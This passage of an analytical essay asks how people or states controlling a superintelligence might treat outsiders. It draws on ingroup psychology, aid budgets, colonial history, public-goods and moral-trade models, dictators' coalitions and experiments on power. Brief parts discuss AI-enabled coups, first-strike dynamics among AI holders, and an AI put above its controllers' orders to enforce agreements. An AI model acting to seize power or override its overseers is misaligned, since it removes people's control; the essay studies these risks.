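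*Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup* (Grigoryan, Seo and colleagues, 2023) separated moral difference from past conflict by inventing groups that supposedly differed in their moral beliefs but had no history with each other. Members of these groups favoured insiders slightly more than members of groups not based on morality did, but they were no more hostile to outsiders and cooperated more with everyone. So the hostility in the German study probably came from past conflict as much as from moral difference. If so, a controller would be most dangerous to groups that have a history of conflict with the controller's own group, and more likely to ignore the rest.

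### Could kindness and hostility have evolved together?

In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) try to explain why people risk their lives for their group. Their computer model has 20 groups of 26 people. Each person is either altruistic towards fellow members or not, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them. Within any group, tolerant people who are not altruists do best, because they benefit from dealing with other groups and leave the sacrifices to others. Hostile altruists do worse individually, but only they are willing to fight. Groups with many of them win wars, and their children settle the losers' land.

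Over a very long period, the population spends most of its time in one of two conditions. In one, nearly everyone is tolerant but not altruistic, and war is rare. In the other, nearly everyone is a hostile altruist, and war kills 3.6% of the population in each generation. People who are both altruistic and tolerant never become common.

If human evolution went this way, a leader's sacrifices for the nation would be poor evidence of goodwill towards foreigners. But the model shows only that the two traits could have evolved together, and many people are kind to both insiders and outsiders.

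Choi and Bowles also assume that unequal strength leads to war. In their model, the chance that two hostile groups fight equals the difference between their shares of fighters. If fighters make up 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the chance is 20%. If the stronger group then wins, half of the losers who survived the battle die too. With a gap of 40 percentage points, all of them die. The rule is an assumption of the model, not a result, and was chosen because people and other primates tend to avoid evenly matched fights. If this assumption is right, outsiders would be in the most danger when one group has the only superintelligence, because that group would have a larger advantage than any group has ever had.

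### What rich countries spend at home and abroad

Government budgets show how people treat outsiders when large sums are involved. The OECD's *Social spending* estimates that member governments spent an average of 20.5% of national output on social programmes in 2022. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts foreign aid from the main donor countries at $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of their combined national income. The two groups of countries differ slightly, but the share spent on social programmes is nearly 80 times as large. The donors spent about 13% of the aid at home, on refugees who had already arrived.

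Loyalty explains only part of this. Much social spending resembles insurance, which people pay for while they work and expect to benefit from later. Public pensions cost 8.1% of output in 2024, according to another OECD study reported by the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025). Excluding pensions, domestic social spending is still almost 50 times as large as aid, though health care and unemployment benefits are partly insurance too.

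Votes explain some of the rest, because a government that cuts pensions may lose office, but people abroad who lose aid can't vote against it. Aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest annual fall on record, and American aid fell by 56.9%. The OECD expects another 5.8% fall in 2026. Private donors don't need anyone's vote, but Americans still send only about a twentieth of their donations to international causes, according to the annual *Giving USA* reports. They give far more to religion, much of it to their own congregations. So strong favouritism remains without electoral pressure, though it is much weaker than in government budgets.

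Donors also favour some outsiders over others. In 2025 they gave Ukraine $44.9 billion and all of sub-Saharan Africa $29.2 billion, including money from European Union institutions. This was more than $1,000 per person in Ukraine and less than $25 per person in sub-Saharan Africa, although much of Ukraine's money came as loans and the African figure leaves out aid sent through bodies such as the World Bank. European donors may feel closer to Ukrainians, but they also have reason to fear Russia, and the budgets don't show how much each motive mattered.

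If the donors' income grew a thousandfold and they still gave 0.26% of it, everyone living elsewhere would get about $24,000 a year. But the rate has fallen as donors have become richer, from about 0.5% in the early 1960s. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden now exceed the United Nations target of 0.7%.

### Leopold's two governments

Leopold II reigned in Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and ruled the Congo as his personal possession from 1885 to 1908. During his reign, Belgium limited child labour and extended the vote to all men. In the Congo, his agents took women hostage to make their husbands gather rubber, and his soldiers cut off people's hands. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so estimates of the deaths range from about one million to more than ten million.

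Group loyalty and Leopold's greater power over the Congolese could each explain the contrast between his rule in Belgium and in the Congo. Legal differences could also explain it, because Belgium's constitution required a minister to countersign his acts, while in the Congo he ruled by decree. Only comparisons with other cases can distinguish between these explanations.

Belgian troops shot dead at least a dozen strikers in 1886, which suggests that loyalty to Belgians as a group wasn't very strong. Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese, ruled the Congo from 1965 to 1997 and looted it on a huge scale, so plunder doesn't require a foreign ruler. Bueno de Mesquita argued in 2007 that the number of supporters Leopold depended on in each country explains the contrast better than racism does. But Mobutu's rule killed far fewer people than Leopold's, so contempt for Africans may still help explain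 how extreme the violence became under Leopold.

The Belgian parliament took over the Congo in 1908, and the worst abuses declined. The Belgians were still much stronger than the Congolese and had no new reason to feel kinship with them, so the improvement supports the explanation based on legal limits. Falling profits may also have contributed, because wild rubber was running out and plantations in Asia were beginning to replace it. Parliament acted after a long campaign by British and other foreign reformers, who had nothing to gain from helping the Congolese. Their success is evidence against any view that people care only about their own group.

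France, however, had an elected parliament throughout, and in 1899 it leased much of its neighbouring colony to private companies, whose agents also used hostages and forced labour to collect rubber. Constitutional limits at home did little for people who had no vote and no access to the courts that enforced those limits. This suggests that group membership mattered partly because it determined whom the law protected. A controller with no special affection for compatriots might still treat them better than foreigners if domestic courts or voters could still partly constrain the controller.

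cousin_it gives the example of India, where famines killed many millions under British rule and largely ended after independence. But independence gave Indians rulers from their own country and the power to vote them out at the same time, so it doesn't show which of the two saved them.

### A democracy that took its neighbours' land

The dispossession of Native Americans is a clearer case of an electorate harming outsiders. In 1830 Congress authorised the president to move Native nations west of the Mississippi, though the law passed the House of Representatives by only a handful of votes. The Cherokees had a written constitution and a newspaper, and many farmed as their white neighbours did, but they were still treated as outsiders. Georgia gave their land to white residents by lottery. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the removal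 went ahead, and around 4,000 of some 16,000 Cherokees died during it.

As Herd noted, the settlers wanted land. That explains why they took land from someone, but not why they took it from the Cherokees but mostly bought it from one another. Group loyalty could explain the difference, and so could the Cherokees' lack of votes and weapons.

The United States continued to take Native American land after it had become the largest economy in the world. Between 1887 and 1934, Native Americans lost about 90 million of their remaining 138 million acres under a policy of dividing shared land into private plots. Some supporters of the policy believed that private farms would help Native families. A controller who meant well could do similar harm to outsiders by deciding for them how they should live.

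### Governments that want to lead in AI

Governments already describe advanced AI in national terms. In the White House's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan also proposed exporting American AI systems to countries willing to join an American alliance. This implies that other countries would get access to AI in return for loyalty. Only allies that supply something the United States needs, such as advanced chips, can bargain over the terms, which rules out poor countries with nothing to offer.

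China announced in 2017 that it aimed to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI and warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise the technology. This offer appears more generous to outsiders than the American plan, but a country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the leader to share. Neither commits its government to giving foreigners a share of the income from AI.

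These statements are weak evidence of what either government would do with a superintelligence. Leaders make them partly to please voters or officials at home, and partly because they fear what a rival would do if it got ahead. A government that wanted dominance only for safety could be generous once it was safe, but one that valued being ahead for its own sake, much as Tajfel's schoolboys did, would have no more reason to share after winning than before.

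### Has the circle of concern widened?

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that people have gradually extended moral concern from family and tribe to nation and then to humanity, partly because reasoning makes it hard to defend an arbitrary boundary. If this continues, a controller might start by favouring one country and end up caring about everyone.

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is among the best evidence that people will sometimes make large sacrifices for outsiders. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that it cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years, around seven times the share that rich countries now spend on aid. But they concluded that the campaigners cared less about humanity as a whole than about cleansing their own nation of sin. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire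 in the 1830s, it paid £20 million in compensation to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

The circle of moral concern can also shrink. German Jews had equal legal rights from 1871 and lost their citizenship in 1935. Excluded groups have often had to fight for inclusion through strikes, boycotts and revolts, which would not work against a controller who needed nobody.

People have also become more willing to condemn harm to foreigners than to share money with them. Few voters in rich countries would now defend taking hostages in a colony, but voters there accept aid budgets of a quarter of one per cent of national income. A controller with these voters' values would probably leave foreigners unharmed but give them very little.

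## What changes when several people or states share control

Several people could share control of one superintelligence, for example by letting it act only on orders that most of them approved. Or several people or states could each have a superintelligence that obeyed only them. In both cases, the result would depend on how the controllers dealt with one another as well as on what each of them wanted. The same slightly generous people might end world poverty together, ignore it, or use all their resources to defeat each other.

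### Things that everyone wants a little

Ending world poverty and ending factory farming are moral public goods, which many people want but none will pay for alone. *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (Forethought, 2026), by William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that he benefited equally from the relief of poverty, whoever paid for it. People might therefore all be willing to contribute, but only if assured that everyone else would.

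MacAskill and his co-authors imagine ten billion people with identical tastes and $100 trillion between them. Each person's satisfaction is

√*x* + 0.025 *y* + 0.000000000005 *g*

where *x* is the number of dollars the person spends on basics such as food and shelter, *y* the number they spend on private projects, and *g* the number that everyone together spends on shared goods. Private projects matter only to the person who pays for them. One example is running simulated copies of oneself. Shared goods are things everybody values, such as new civilisations full of happy people. The last number in the formula is five trillionths, so people value a dollar of private projects five billion times as much as a dollar of shared goods.

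An extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls as people buy more and reaches 0.025 at $400. After that, private projects are the better purchase. A lone ruler with the whole $100 trillion would therefore spend $400 on basics and the rest on private projects. If ten billion people had $10,000 each and acted separately, each would spend $400 on basics and $9,600 on private projects. Nobody would spend anything on shared goods in either case.

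Now suppose the ten billion people all agree to pay the same amount towards shared goods. Each dollar a person gives up then brings ten billion dollars of shared goods, which adds ten billion times five trillionths, or 0.05. That is twice what a private project adds, so people drop their private projects. Each person spends $100 on basics, the point at which another dollar of basics would also add 0.05, and puts the remaining $9,900 into shared goods.

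| Who controls the $100 trillion | Basics | Private projects | Shared goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people with an agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The agreement leaves people better off by their own standards without making anyone more altruistic. Each person gets 505 units of satisfaction under the agreement, compared with 260 when acting separately.

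But anyone could do better still by breaking it. A person who kept the whole $10,000 would get 755 units: 260 from spending it on themselves and 495 from the shared goods that everyone else was paying for. Economists call this free-riding. If everyone does it, there are no shared goods and everyone is back at 260. A tax solves the problem because nobody can refuse to pay while others pay. Someone voting on a tax of $9,900 per person chooses between 505 units with the tax and 260 without it.

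MacAskill and his co-authors now doubt that voluntary contracts could replace taxes, though they initially hoped so because superintelligence should make deals easier to arrange. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if a single person refuses. If 90% of signatures are enough, each person is tempted to stay out and let the others pay. In one calculation, 100 million people would each get $900 worth of benefit for every dollar they paid, yet the contract had only a 0.001% chance of attracting enough signatures. With future technology, people might alter their own minds to stop caring about a shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it.

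Taxes have drawbacks too, because a majority can tax people for things they don't value. Taxes also require an authority that can make everyone pay, which exists within a country but not between rival superpowers.

### How many people must share power

If everyone in a group agrees to put a dollar toward shared goods, each person's dollar secures ten billion dollars of spending in a group of ten billion, but only twelve dollars in a group of twelve. In the example, shared goods are worth buying only if at least five billion people take part. A committee of twelve that owned everything would buy none unless each member valued a dollar of shared goods at least a twelfth as much as a dollar of private projects. MacAskill and his co-authors think it quite plausible that people will value their private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared goods. If so, two superpowers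 or the board of an AI company would spend their money much as a lone ruler would, and only a very large electorate would spend more on shared goods.

The result also depends on the shape of people's preferences. Evidence from experiments and from billionaires' giving best fits people who give away a roughly fixed share of what they have. The agreement would not change how much such people give. If everyone always gave 6% to shared goods, the total would be $6 trillion in all three rows of the table. MacAskill and his co-authors accept that people behave this way today, since donors who learn that a charity does far more good than they thought rarely give much more. They suspect this will change once people are rich enough to have satisfied all their limited wants.

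For some preferences, a single ruler is better for shared goods. Suppose each person wants $8,000 for themselves before they will pay for anything else, even under an agreement, and wants nothing more for themselves after that. A single ruler would keep $8,000 and spend nearly all of the $100 trillion on shared goods. Ten billion people would keep $80 trillion between them and spend only $20 trillion on shared goods. Spreading wealth among people who can't make agreements can also be the worst arrangement, because each has personal wants to satisfy first and none can count on the others to contribute.

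People must also share some moral goals, and those goals must be good. A large majority could agree to pay to have wrongdoers punished harshly, and the world would then have been better off if they had spent the money on themselves.

A nationalist would pool money with compatriots but not with foreigners. MacAskill and his co-authors consider someone who values a dollar spent on private projects at 1, a dollar of benefits to the nation at 0.01, and a dollar of benefits to everyone at 0.0001. One billion of the world's ten billion people share this person's nationality and values. If they all agree to contribute, each person's dollar brings a billion dollars of national benefits, which the nationalist values at 10 million. Under a worldwide agreement, each dollar brings ten billion dollars of universal benefits, which the nationalist values at only 1 million. The nationalist would prefer the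 worldwide agreement only if national benefits were worth less than ten times as much as universal ones. So people can overcome free-riding and act on a sincere moral concern, and still leave outsiders with nothing.

A lone ruler might still fund shared goods for one unusual reason. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many other rulers who reason in much the same way, so a ruler who chose to fund shared goods would have evidence that many others had done the same. MacAskill and his co-authors call this evidential cooperation in large worlds. It would remove the temptation to free-ride, but only for rulers who accept a disputed theory of rational choice and care about places they can never reach.

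### Deals between people with different values

People who want different things can also gain by making deals. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Even direct opponents can trade this way. If one person plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and another plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity, their gifts roughly cancel out, and both might prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam.

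Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applies the idea to a race for control of advanced AI. One movement wants to preserve wild ecosystems. The other wants to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each has an even chance of winning and values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But they could agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals while keeping the species that the first movement cares about most. If both value this compromise at 60, both do better than by fighting.

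The deal would fail if either side thought it had more than a 60% chance of winning. It would also fail with people who would rather gamble on getting everything than accept a guaranteed half. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would then be worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so a 50% chance of getting everything would be twice as good as a guaranteed half. A fanatic who wanted one creed everywhere might make the same choice.

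The gains from such a deal are often modest. If two parties of equal wealth both want as much as possible of different things, trade can at most double what each gets, because the best outcome for either is to have both shares used exactly as it would like. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people can agree on what matters most and still have nothing to trade, as when both value worship above all but worship different gods. Trade works better when the parties want different resources. For example, people who want a pleasant human society could take the Milky Way, and those who want as many happy beings as possible could take the other galaxies.

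Some deals of this kind already exist. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia protected parts of the Amazon. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025) reports that more than 140 similar swaps have followed. Pelc also surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and found that large majorities were open to moral trades with their opponents. They were more open to trades over party politics than over abortion, and people with strong views were less willing. Their main practical worry was whether they could trust the other side. The controllers of a superintelligence would probably have strong views and far more at stake than a donation, so they may be less willing to trade than these majorities suggest.

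Tomasik expects each side in a bargain to get roughly what it could have expected from a fight, so people with no share of control would have nothing to bargain with. They could still benefit if one of the controllers cared about them. Moorhouse and MacAskill make this argument about conscious AI systems. If most people cared little about such systems but could treat them well without giving up much, a minority that did care could bargain for better treatment. Nobody could do that under a single indifferent ruler.

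### Threats

A controller could also exploit what others care about. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved. A ruler who cared nothing for the people of a poor country could similarly threaten to harm them unless a rival who did care gave in to the ruler's demands.

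Controllers who care about others are the most exposed to threats and probably the least willing to make them. They could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. If controllers did carry out a few threats, the harm could outweigh a great deal of good, since causing suffering may take fewer resources than causing happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether all the parties would accept a legal system that prevented threats. Pooling money for a common cause may make the problem worse, because someone who threatens the cause can put pressure on all its supporters at once.

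One advantage of having a single controller is that a ruler without rivals has nobody to extort. Each additional controller makes it more likely that at least one is malevolent enough to make extortionate threats.

### One controller or many

Competition could also make controllers less generous. In the 2026 exchange with Herd, cousin_it expects the winners to be those who care least about ordinary people. Under a single ruler, ordinary people depend on one person's character, but if ten rivals fight until one is left, the survivor may be the least caring of the ten.

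Herd also fears rivalry, but concludes that there should be as few controllers as possible. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd argued that the holders of powerful AI would face a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking even though all would prefer peace. Whoever attacked first would probably win, because AI that can improve itself could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

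The danger grows with the number of holders. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to use AI to cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of ten holders is willing is about 1%. That chance rises to 63% with a thousand holders and nearly 100% with a million. Herd doubts that defenders could prepare for every kind of attack. The alternative is to watch everyone closely enough to stop attacks in advance, but the watchers would then have the kind of concentrated power that people had hoped to avoid by spreading AI widely.

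cousin_it replies that defences improve too. As attackers get better AI, so do the people and governments defending against them, and the largest threats are also the easiest to detect. Even now, only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons. cousin_it therefore expects that small groups will remain unable to threaten the whole world, and that their AI will be useful mainly for self-reliance and for resisting the powerful. A commenter objected that this is a bet on defence winning against every dangerous technology that individuals ever acquire, when one exception could be enough for disaster. cousin_it conceded that some cases might not fit, but thought the danger from overlords much more certain.

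In cousin_it's account, much of the defence comes from "the big guy with the big AI". If governments or companies have AI strong enough to stop everyone else's attacks, they already hold most of the power, and weaker AI may do little to restrain them. Herd's proposal has a similar difficulty, because the world can get down to one controller only if the others give up or lose, and trying to force them could start the war Herd wants to prevent.

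Herd and cousin_it disagree less than it first seems. Herd wrote in the comments that cousin_it was mainly warning against putting an elite in charge, while Herd was warning against giving everyone AI capable of taking over the world, and that people could heed both warnings. That would require having few superintelligences but giving many people a say in what they do. MacAskill and his co-authors favour something similar, with power spread widely under a government that can tax. Herd thinks that even a small cooperative group in control of one AI would be safer than a single person, because averaging the members' wishes would remove most of the risk from any one member's terrible wishes. But this works only if no member can gain by turning on the others.

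### Whether a ruling group stays a group

Dictators and their inner circles face the same problem of sharing control, and they often fail to solve it. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik examined how authoritarian leaders lost power between 1946 and 2008, leaving out those who died naturally or left by a regular procedure such as an election. Of the 303 leaders whose fate he could establish, insiders from the leader's circle, government or security forces removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

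According to Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships over the same period were irregular, meaning that they broke official rules or established conventions. Insiders therefore forced out the leader in a little under half of all changes. These figures don't measure what dictators feared most, though, because a ruler who spends heavily on preventing uprisings will rarely lose power in one.

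Svolik attributes the betrayals to the lack of an outside authority that could hold a dictator and his allies to their agreements. The allies can deter the dictator from taking more than his share only by threatening to overthrow him. But a rebellion might fail, and each ally is unsure what the others will do, so a dictator can sometimes get away with a small grab for power. Each success makes the next one easier. Stalin began as first among equals and ended with unlimited power over every Soviet official. Once a dictator has that much power, his allies can no longer remove him. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign invasion toppled Saddam Hussein, and an uprising toppled Muammar Gaddafi.

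Many dictatorships have a ruling council or a legislature. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, argue that regular meetings with fixed rules let a ruler's allies see what he is doing, so that they don't rebel on mere suspicion. But a council restrains a ruler only while its members can credibly threaten to rebel. In their model, a ruler who controls 30% of the power and needs 50% to govern must find allies who control another 20%. If his share rises above 50%, he needs no allies and can abandon the council. The history of the Soviet Politburo fits this account, as do the paper's statistical tests of when dictatorships keep their legislatures.

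AI could increase a ruler's share of power very quickly. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that generals and ministers would lose their leverage if a leader had an entire AI workforce loyal to him alone. A committee in charge of a superintelligence could break down in the same way if one member gained private control of the system, even if every member had sincerely agreed to share it.

### What makes agreements hold

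Sharing control could make ordinary people much safer or put them in much greater danger. Purely as an illustration, suppose 36% of possible controllers care nothing about outsiders, the same as the share of dictator-game players who gave nothing. Suppose also that group members are no more alike than strangers.

| Arrangement | Chance that outsiders get nothing |
|---|---|
| One ruler | 36% |
| Five controllers who keep their agreements, so that any one of them can bargain on outsiders' behalf | 0.6% |
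| Five rivals who fight until the least caring one wins | 89% |

If the five keep their agreements, outsiders need only one of them to care about outsiders, but if they fight to the end, one who doesn't care is enough to ruin the outsiders' chances. A real contest would not reward stinginess so reliably, and real controllers might resemble one another. Even so, the five have the same motives in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from whether they can hold each other to a bargain.

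The two movements in Tomasik's example could reach a compromise worth 60 to each. Suppose either could cheat by secretly continuing to build its own AI. A side that cheats while the other keeps its word has a 90% chance of total victory, which is worth 90 to it and 10 to the other. If both cheat, they face an even fight worth 50 to each. Each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so the deal collapses even though both prefer it to fighting.

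The deal could survive if an authority punished cheating, or if no victory were permanent. Suppose the two sides face the same choice every year, and neither will cooperate again after the other has cheated. A side that cheats gets 90 in the first year and 50 in every later year, while a side that keeps the deal gets 60 every year. After five years, the side that cheated has 290 and the side that kept the deal has 300. Keeping the deal is therefore the better choice if both sides expect the rivalry to last more than four years and neither knows which year will be the last. But if the first victory is permanent, the winner never faces the later years in which it would have got less because it cheated.

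Cooperation is therefore most likely if rivals can catch up with whoever is ahead, or if they can make a binding agreement before anyone's lead becomes permanent. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make ironclad contracts possible, which would give controllers the outside authority to enforce agreements that dictators and their allies have always lacked. But an AI that obeys one controller will enforce only the promises its controller wants to keep. To bind rivals, the AI would have to put their agreement above orders from any of them, and the rivals would have to build and trust it while each still had a chance of winning outright.

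## Whether secure power makes people worse or better

A forecast based on a controller's initial motives may not hold for long, because people change. A controller whose superintelligence kept them healthy might rule for centuries, and how ruling changed them could matter more than their original motives. In 1887 the historian Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. If he was right, even a decent controller would get worse. Herd predicts the opposite for a controller whose power is secure.

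### Herd's argument

Herd accepts that powerful people have often behaved badly, but blames this on the struggle for power. Every ruler so far has had to worry about being overthrown, and many monarchs knew that losing the throne could mean torture and death for them and their families. Frightened rulers have a reason to kill possible rivals, and rulers short of money have a reason to take more from their subjects. Herd thinks some of the worst abuses of Russian serfs came from nobles facing financial ruin.

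Rulers also act on bad information, because subordinates tell them what they want to hear. In the late 1950s the party chief of Ryazan, a Soviet region, promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. He kept the promise by slaughtering so many animals that he crippled production for years afterward. Herd suspects that such mistakes caused most of the deaths under dictatorships.

A controller with the only superintelligence would have nobody to fear, plenty of everything and accurate advice. Herd expects such a person to behave better at once, because cruelty would bring no advantage. He also expects them to become a better person over decades, because circumstances shape character more than we usually assume. Herd imagines a ruler who hears harmless critics call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and asks his AI whether they have a point. Herd doubts that people can hold grudges for centuries,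 and thinks most would rather be a great hero than a great villain if both were equally easy.

Security seems much more likely to improve a ruler's behaviour than his character. Herd says that secure power "purifies", meaning that it gives people time to make their beliefs and values more consistent. That helps only if their values were mostly good to begin with. Herd acknowledges that a ruler who on balance wished others ill might come to do so more consistently.

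When a commenter pressed this point, Herd replied that nobody's values need to change, because a slight surplus of goodwill over ill will would be enough. This claim is more cautious, but if the surplus is slight, power would have to corrupt a ruler only a little to reverse it.

### Comfort and complacency

The same commenter argued that comfort makes people complacent. People often re-examine their lives only when something feels wrong and they can no longer distract themselves, and a superintelligence could supply endless distractions. The commenter imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks an AI for and never faces a difficulty he didn't request. Such a child probably wouldn't grow into a wise adult. The comparison is a little unfair to adults, who have already spent decades learning to live with other people, but a ruler would no longer need to practise that skill.

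Herd can answer that a ruler has centuries to start reflecting. If he has a 1% chance each year of beginning to reflect seriously, the chance that he has begun after 300 years is about 95%. But extra time helps only while he remains open to changing his mind, and he might first do something that prevents it, such as asking the AI to remove his doubts or make him permanently content. If the chance of that is also 1% a year, the chance that he ever reflects is only about 50%, however long he rules. If it is 3% a year, the chance that he ever reflects falls to about 25%.

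Safety from revolt would not stop a ruler from caring what people thought of him. Another commenter observed that many people today are physically safe but still anxious about others' opinions, and that a dictator might reshape the culture so that people keep thinking well of him. Herd replied that this worry is much milder than the fear of torture, and that the simplest way to be liked is to give people what they want. cousin_it instead expects a ruler with a flattering AI to gradually become self-important, until other people seem less real to him.

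### Experiments on power

The best-known psychological theory of what power does to people, called approach theory, comes from a 2003 paper by Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson. They argued that people with power meet more rewards and fewer threats, so they go after what they want with less hesitation, while people without power watch for danger and hold back. Under this theory, power may lead a greedy person to take more and a kind one to give more, because both feel freer to do as they like. If so, power mostly reveals motives people already had.

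Many experiments on power only ask people to remember or imagine having it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave people real power over money in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). They recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and randomly chose 162 as leaders. Each leader set the pay of one or three anonymous followers in the same room.

By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or take an extra 50 points and reduce the follower's total by 60. Some leaders could also take an extra 150 points and reduce the follower's total by 180. Whenever a leader took points, the follower lost more than the leader gained. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader took points.

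| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Bendahan and his co-authors conclude that power corrupts, but some of their result has a simpler explanation. They kept the total loss the same when there were three followers, so each lost 20 points instead of 60, which some leaders may have found easier to justify. The fourth option tripled what a leader could gain, so leaders with more power also faced more temptation. They made only one decision, so they had no time to change as people.

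A second experiment followed 168 leaders through fifteen rounds. Before it began, participants voted on what a responsible leader should do, and only 3.3% chose taking from followers. The researchers told everyone the result. They then gave 72 randomly chosen leaders two more followers after five rounds, and a more lucrative way to take after ten. Leaders took the most when they had both high power and high testosterone. Those who had scored well on a test of honesty took less at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. This counts against Herd more than the first experiment does, because the leaders knew what others thought was right and some decent people still took more. However, the leaders could make money by taking from followers, and a controller of superintelligence might not have that motive.

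*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) used the same design with 177 student leaders and partly confirmed the results. Leaders with more options again made more selfish choices. Having more followers made leaders' reasoning about moral dilemmas less principled, but the evidence that this led them to take more was only suggestive.

Giurge and her co-authors also mention a 2008 study by Michel Handgraaf and colleagues that is a little closer to a controller's position. Power generally made people more selfish, but less so when the other person was completely powerless. Perhaps people see someone with a little power as an opponent and someone with none as a responsibility. This gives Herd some support, although the participants were only dividing money, and being helpless did not protect Leopold's Congolese subjects.

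### Does power bring out what is already there?

Approach theory suggests that good people should behave better when they gain power, and one study found this. In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues measured moral identity, meaning how much being caring, fair and honest matters to someone's self-image. In their experiment, students wrote about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day, and then each could take up to ten points from a shared pool. Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, students with a strong moral identity took about 5.5 points and those with a weak one took about 7.5. A survey of working adults showed a similar pattern.

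These results fit Herd's idea of purification but are in tension with Bendahan's finding that honesty did not protect leaders. Bendahan's experiment probably deserves more weight, because its leaders had real power over other people's pay. Participants who only write about power may not feel powerful, and they may guess what the researchers expect. *Redefining power in social psychology*, a 2025 overview, notes that the field had lacked a validated measure of how people feel at the moment they gain or lose power. Some predicted effects have also failed to appear. *When those who know do share* found that power did not make people keep useful information from their group.

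Some evidence also suggests that power inflates people's opinion of themselves. Mead and colleagues (2018) told each of 206 participants that they had the best score on a leadership test. They then made half of them the boss of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards, and gave the others equal control, according to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*. Among people with high testosterone, being the boss increased feelings of entitlement and willingness to exploit others. This supports cousin_it's fear about self-importance, but the experiment was far too short to show whether the effect lasts, grows or wears off.

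### The fear of losing power

Herd's argument depends on the difference between secure and insecure power, which few experiments have examined. Maner and Mead (2010) ran five that did, reported in *The essential tension between leadership and power*. Leaders mostly acted in their group's interest. But when they could lose their position, those with a strong desire for dominance withheld valuable information from the group and excluded a highly skilled member. They stopped doing this when their group was competing with another. *Unstable power threatens the powerful and challenges the powerless* found that people in powerful roles showed heart and blood-vessel responses typical of threat when they could lose those roles.

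Barclay and Benard (2013), in *Who Cries Wolf, and When?*, compared positions that people had to defend with positions that changed hands by chance. In each group of three, one member received 80 laboratory dollars a round and the others received 50. Members could pay into a common fund to reduce a danger that could wipe out everyone's earnings. They could also pay to make the danger look worse than it was. This frightened the others into contributing more, which left them with less money to compete for the top position.

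When members could compete for that position, its holder spent 2.3% of their money on exaggerating the danger, and the others spent 0.5%. When a computer reassigned the position at random, the holder spent 1.7% and the others 1.2%, so the gap shrank from 1.8 percentage points to 0.5. Most of the leaders' extra deception seems to have come from having a position to defend, but being privileged made some difference even without competition. Holders in the random version still weren't secure, since they often lost the position and could do nothing about it.

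These results support Herd's claim that fear of losing power makes some leaders worse, but nobody has tested the claim that security makes people better than they were before they had power. No experiment has involved secure or absolute power. The participants controlled small rewards for a short time, under researchers who set the rules and could end the session.

### Are rich people less ethical?

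Wealth gives people security for much longer than an experiment can. In 2012 Paul Piff and colleagues reported seven studies in which people of higher social class behaved worse. For example, drivers of more expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers, and people who ranked themselves higher in society were more likely to lie in a negotiation. The results, which newspapers covered widely, seemed to confirm that privilege makes people behave worse.

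Later, larger studies contradict these findings. In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (2021), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop delivered letters to the wrong homes to see who would send them on. People in expensive homes were no less likely to do so than people in cheap ones. This is a good test because the occupants didn't know that researchers were watching.

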